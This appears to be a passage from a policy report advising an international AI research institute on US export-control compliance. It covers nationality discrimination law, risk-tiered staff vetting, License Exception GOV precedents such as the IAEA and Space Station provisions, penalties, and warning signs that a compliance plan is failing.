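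In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race. An employer has a defense if another British law requires it to treat people differently by nationality, but the EAR is not a British law. A London lab that keeps a Chinese employee from a file only because of US rules could face a claim. In the EU, an employer generally can't treat citizens of one member state worse than those of another. Protection for people from outside the EU varies more. French employment law, for example, covers nationality. At these sites, the institute should look for a US safe harbor before it restricts anyone, and get local legal advice if it can't find one.

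### Vetting people by risk

Khawam and Schnabel propose that labs vet individuals by the damage they could do, instead of excluding people by nationality. They cite estimates that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, and that 38 percent of those who publish at leading AI conferences earned their first degree in China. If US labs became unwilling to hire such people, many would work for competitors.

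Under one proposal, for most employees a lab would only check immigration status and compare names with restricted-party lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether models can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their contacts with certain countries. The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would fill out a detailed questionnaire and undergo continued checks after hiring. NIST, a US government research agency, already grades its research-security reviews as low, medium or high risk.

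The proposal is limited because vetting can't replace a license the rules require for a Chinese citizen, however trustworthy she is. Khawam and Schnabel accept this. They would keep some Chinese researchers away from tests designed to produce weapons information, because the US arms-export rules have a policy of denying licenses for Chinese nationals. Their proposal is therefore partly advice to labs and partly an argument about how the government should write its next control.

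Vetting also makes mistakes. Suppose one of the institute's 300 staff would pass secrets to a foreign government, and a check wrongly flags 5 percent of honest people. The check would flag about 15 honest employees and, at best, the one who would pass secrets. This is a reason to use deeper checks only for people with more sensitive access. If only 20 people can copy the weights and only they get the deepest check, it would wrongly flag about one of them.

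Those mistakes would fall unevenly, because questions about contacts with China mostly affect people with family there. C4ISRNET (2026) reports that some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. David Cattler, a former head of the agency that screens people for US security clearances, said automated tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent. Khawam and Schnabel could fairly reply that a ban by nationality would harm the same people more.

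We are more worried about secrecy. California law gives people the right to request copies of certain background reports that employers order from outside companies. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress override parts of this law for sensitive AI jobs, or that the government keep the evidence and give the lab only a recommendation. Showing a suspected spy the evidence could reveal how investigators found it, but if it is withheld, an employee could lose her project without learning why. If a lab uses such recommendations, someone independent should be able to see the evidence and hear the employee's appeal.

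A June 2026 presidential memorandum listed help with vetting as one form of support agencies could offer AI companies. Our institute is headquartered abroad, so it shouldn't count on that help. In London, a British security clearance might serve a similar purpose for some staff.

### Could an international lab get a standing exception?

An international lab would be easier to run with advance permission covering its whole staff. The closest precedent is License Exception GOV, which covers certain governments and international organizations. eCFR's *Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* contains the text in force in June 2026. Another section of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restricts which license exceptions can cover advanced chips, so the lab would have to read both sections and any changes from November.

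#### Cooperating governments

License Exception GOV lets exporters send many items to agencies of cooperating governments for official use. The cooperating governments are the national governments of countries in Country Group A:1, which includes Britain, France and Germany, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. An intergovernmental organization also counts if all its members are cooperating governments. The European Space Agency qualifies, but the United Nations and the World Bank do not.

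A private nonprofit like our institute can't use this provision. An AI lab that Britain, France, Germany and Singapore created by treaty might qualify, but it would lose that status if China joined. The headquarters test for chips depends on location instead, so a treaty body in Geneva passes it even with China as a member. The founders of an international lab therefore have to consider both its location and its membership.

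Even if a lab qualifies for GOV, the exception might not cover tools for testing whether models can hack, because it excludes certain encryption and cybersecurity items, among others.

#### Nuclear and chemical inspectors

A separate part of License Exception GOV covers the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, which check that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. They can receive equipment and software at named offices and take them to any country for inspections, provided they keep control of them and send them back when they are no longer needed. The exception applies even though China is a member of the IAEA. BIS could take the same approach with an AI lab by naming the lab's sites and limiting what the lab may do with the items.

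The nuclear provision doesn't cover technology, so it isn't a precedent for sharing chip designs. It also bars nationals of certain countries, including Iran, from using some high-performance computers that the agency has upgraded under the exception, even remotely, unless BIS gives permission. The text doesn't refer to a person's most recent citizenship, so the bar might apply to our Canadian researcher if she still holds Iranian citizenship.

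The provision for chemical weapons inspectors is a better model for people who test AI systems. It allows inspectors of any nationality to receive controlled technology related to an inspection site, whether by looking at equipment or in conversation. But the United States agreed to those inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention. No treaty gives anyone a similar right to inspect AI models, so BIS would have less reason to accept the risk.

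#### The International Space Station

Under GOV, exporters can send certain space hardware at short notice to launch sites in Russia, as well as France, Japan and Kazakhstan, for missions to the International Space Station. BIS cited a low risk of diversion when it added this provision (Federal Register, 2010).

This shows that the United States can make an exception for a shared scientific project with a rival. But the exception covers only hardware needed within 45 days, and only people involved in the launch may have access to it. If the launch is delayed, the exporter has six months, with one possible extension, before it must bring the hardware back, destroy it or ask BIS for permission to keep it there. Model weights are much riskier to share because a partner can copy them in minutes and nobody can be sure of getting every copy back.

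#### An agreement with a US agency

The most practical option may be the part of License Exception GOV that covers US government programs with foreign governments and international organizations. An exporter can use it if a formal agreement is in force, the exporter has a contract with the US agency involved, and the head of that agency or a delegate authorizes the export in writing. The authorization must list the items, the recipients and any limits on sharing technology with foreigners.

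BIS has confirmed that this part of GOV can cover NASA's Space Act Agreements, which number more than 600 according to the American Institute of Physics. BIS does not appear to have made a similar decision for AI research. A lab that tests models with a US agency could ask for one, but it would need a government partner, since GOV refers to foreign governments and international organizations. The lab would also depend on the agency to continue the agreement.

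Until BIS writes something new, an ordinary license that covers the permanent staff of each site may be the best substitute.

### Penalties and warning signs

BIS reports that civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025. For each violation, the maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. According to Mondaq, Applied Materials' penalty was twice the transaction value.

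The fixed sum, $374,474 per violation in 2025, matters more to a research lab because showing someone a document usually has no price. If BIS treated ten documents shown to one colleague as ten violations, the limit would be about $3.7 million. Small cases can be expensive too. Luminultra Technologies agreed to pay $685,051 over $33,661 worth of testing equipment that it knew was going to Iran, and over false statements about it. Individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years for willful violations. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US items, which could be worse than a fine for an AI lab.

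The best-known recent case involving foreign employees comes from the State Department, which enforces the arms-export rules. Boeing reached a $51 million settlement over violations that included giving technical data to foreign employees and contractors without permission, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Boeing had filed 24 voluntary disclosures over nearly five years, and the State Department suspended $24 million of the penalty. An AI lab under the EAR would face different limits, but the case shows that unauthorized access inside a company can lead to a large penalty even when the company reports the problem itself.

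Several signs suggest that a plan is failing:

- Nobody is in charge of it. KPMG (2026) describes a California manufacturer with no formal compliance program that sold brushes to two listed Chinese companies for three years and stopped only when BIS told it about the license requirement. It received a suspended penalty of $1.7 million.
- More people can open a controlled folder than have passed an export check, or former visitors still have accounts.
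- Researchers ask a colleague with access to send them a screenshot because the official route takes too long.
- Managers stop interviewing Chinese applicants to avoid the paperwork.
- Nobody has reported a mistake in a year. In a lab of 300 people, it is more likely that staff don't notice mistakes or are afraid to report them.

The institute can test its plan every few months by picking ten controlled files and comparing their access logs with the list of people allowed to open them. If it finds an unauthorized release, it should stop the access, keep the logs and ask its lawyers whether to tell BIS. Reporting a violation voluntarily can greatly reduce the penalty. GlobalFoundries, a US chip manufacturer, paid $500,000 after reporting that it had sent $17.1 million of silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company without a license.
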